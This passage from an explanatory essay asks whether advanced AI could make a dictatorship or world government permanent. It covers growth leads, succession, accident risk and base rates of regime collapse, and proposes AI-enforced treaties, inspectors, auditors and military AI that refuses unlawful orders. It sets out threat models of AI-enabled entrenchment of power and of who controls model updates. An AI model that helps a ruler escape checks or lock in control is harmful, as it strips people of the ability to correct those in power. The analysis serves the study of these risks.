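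MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how a small lead could become decisive. Two economies growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same ratio of sizes. If growth itself speeds up, the leader pulls away even when both follow the same path. In their example, the size of an economy at time *t* is e^(*t*²), and one country is one unit of time ahead of another. The ratio is then e^(2*t*+1), which is about 3 at the start, 20 after one unit of time and 150 after two.

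The example assumes that growth keeps accelerating and that the follower can't copy the leader. But copying a model doesn't give the follower the chips and factories to run it at large scale, so DeepSeek's success doesn't rule out a large lead in military power. Whether such a lead lasts probably depends on how fast AI changes the physical economy. Rivals will have time to catch up if that takes decades, but they may not if it takes two or three years.

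A permanent totalitarian state would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself against outside competition and internal resistance, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. No state has ever eliminated all its rivals, and no totalitarian state has come close to doing so.

### The case against permanence

Even a government that controls the army, the courts and most of the economy may still face correction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from an initial harm to a permanent loss must be justified separately. Neither dependence on AI nor a long period without control is enough to show that the loss is permanent. Someone who claims that a power shift is permanent has to explain why no rival state, leadership split, mutiny or technical failure could ever reverse it.

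Succession would remain a problem unless the ruler gave up some of his own power. If his machines obey him personally, his allies will fight for control of them when he dies. If they obey whoever holds his office, his rivals can gain control of them by taking the office. Programming the machines with fixed goals would avoid both problems, but then the ruler could not change those goals either. Most dictators have wanted to stay free to change their plans, so few may choose to fix the machines' goals even when they can.

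Complex systems also fail in ways that their designers did not foresee. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other quickly. A government run by millions of copies of one model would be such a system, and the identical copies may all make the same mistake at the same time. If people are too frightened to report problems, software trained on what they say could also leave rulers unaware of a crisis until it was too late. But a regime can survive an accident, and if it falls, a worse regime can replace it.

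Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the argument is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky has written that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists this among the weakest parts of his case for this century's importance and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Permanent, or only for generations?

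North Korea shows that a regime doesn't need advanced AI to last for generations. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through two successions and a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. AI that replaced some soldiers and exposed disloyal officials could plausibly help other regimes last as long. A regime might get part of this advantage with fairly crude tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, found that the features that support authoritarian control don't depend on advanced or highly accurate AI.

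If a regime faces a constant yearly risk of collapse, it has an even chance of lasting a thousand years only if that risk is below about 0.07 per cent, or one in 1,400. As a rule of thumb, if something doesn't happen in *n* years of observation, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its yearly rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that a kind of government is this stable would therefore take more than 4,000 years of observation, added up across similar regimes, without a single collapse. History provides no such record, so any case for permanence has to rest on an argument about how the technology works.

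Caplan gives good reasons to think AI could extend oppressive rule by generations, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. Finnveden and colleagues argue reasonably that permanence is technically possible if AI becomes very capable and reliable and no rival can interfere. None of them shows that these conditions are likely to occur together. A permanent dictatorship in one country is much less plausible than a permanent world government, because other countries can keep developing new ways to influence or defeat the dictatorship.

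The sceptics' historical evidence is also limited, because nearly all the regimes that fell depended on human soldiers and officials. If machines took over that work, past regimes would be a poor guide to how long rulers can last. It is reasonable to think permanence unlikely and still take it seriously, because nobody could later correct the mistake of allowing it.

### Could AI enforce limits on power?

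The same technology could also make governments keep their promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could program their automated armies to obey a treaty, or let "treaty bots" enforce an agreement.

An AI inspector might also reduce the risk that arms inspections reveal military secrets. It could examine a weapon's software, report only whether the weapon waits for human approval, and then be erased. Both sides would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector and that the army did not change the software after the inspection.

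AI could also audit officials. A program could compare every face search in Buenos Aires with the list of wanted people and report each mismatch to a court the same day. The surveillance used to find dissidents could also find people plotting a coup. But a ruler who appoints the auditor can tell it what to ignore, and an auditor can only check what an agency records. American agencies did not log the filtered searches that the surveillance court objected to in 2026.

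Military AI could be trained to refuse clearly unlawful orders, such as firing on unarmed protesters or arresting legislators to stop a vote. A short list of such orders would be easier to test than a general instruction to obey the law. This training would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide, and every copy of the AI would refuse at once. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic may discourage suppliers from training refusals on their own, because the court treated them as manipulation. Congress could remove that concern by requiring such refusals in military systems.

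All these limits depend on who can change the software. If the president can order an update, he can make the machines obey unlawful orders. A safer rule would require several independent bodies, such as a court and committees from both parties, to approve any change. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a broader system of checks and balances among the people, the state, companies and AI systems. They acknowledge that it assumes a government structure that can distribute power. It would therefore help least in countries where one person already controls the courts and the army.

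Rival centres of power can also be protected directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI. Both measures would make it harder for one government to gain a decisive lead, but wide access would also help people who want to build biological weapons.

Machines that enforce a good rule too well would also create lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that automated agreements could continue indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them. If two countries had signed a treaty in 1925 that treated their colonies as property, and their machines still enforced it, later generations would have had no peaceful way to correct it. A limit on power that machines enforce should therefore have an expiry date or a way to amend it, but the people it restrains shouldn't be able to amend it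 alone.
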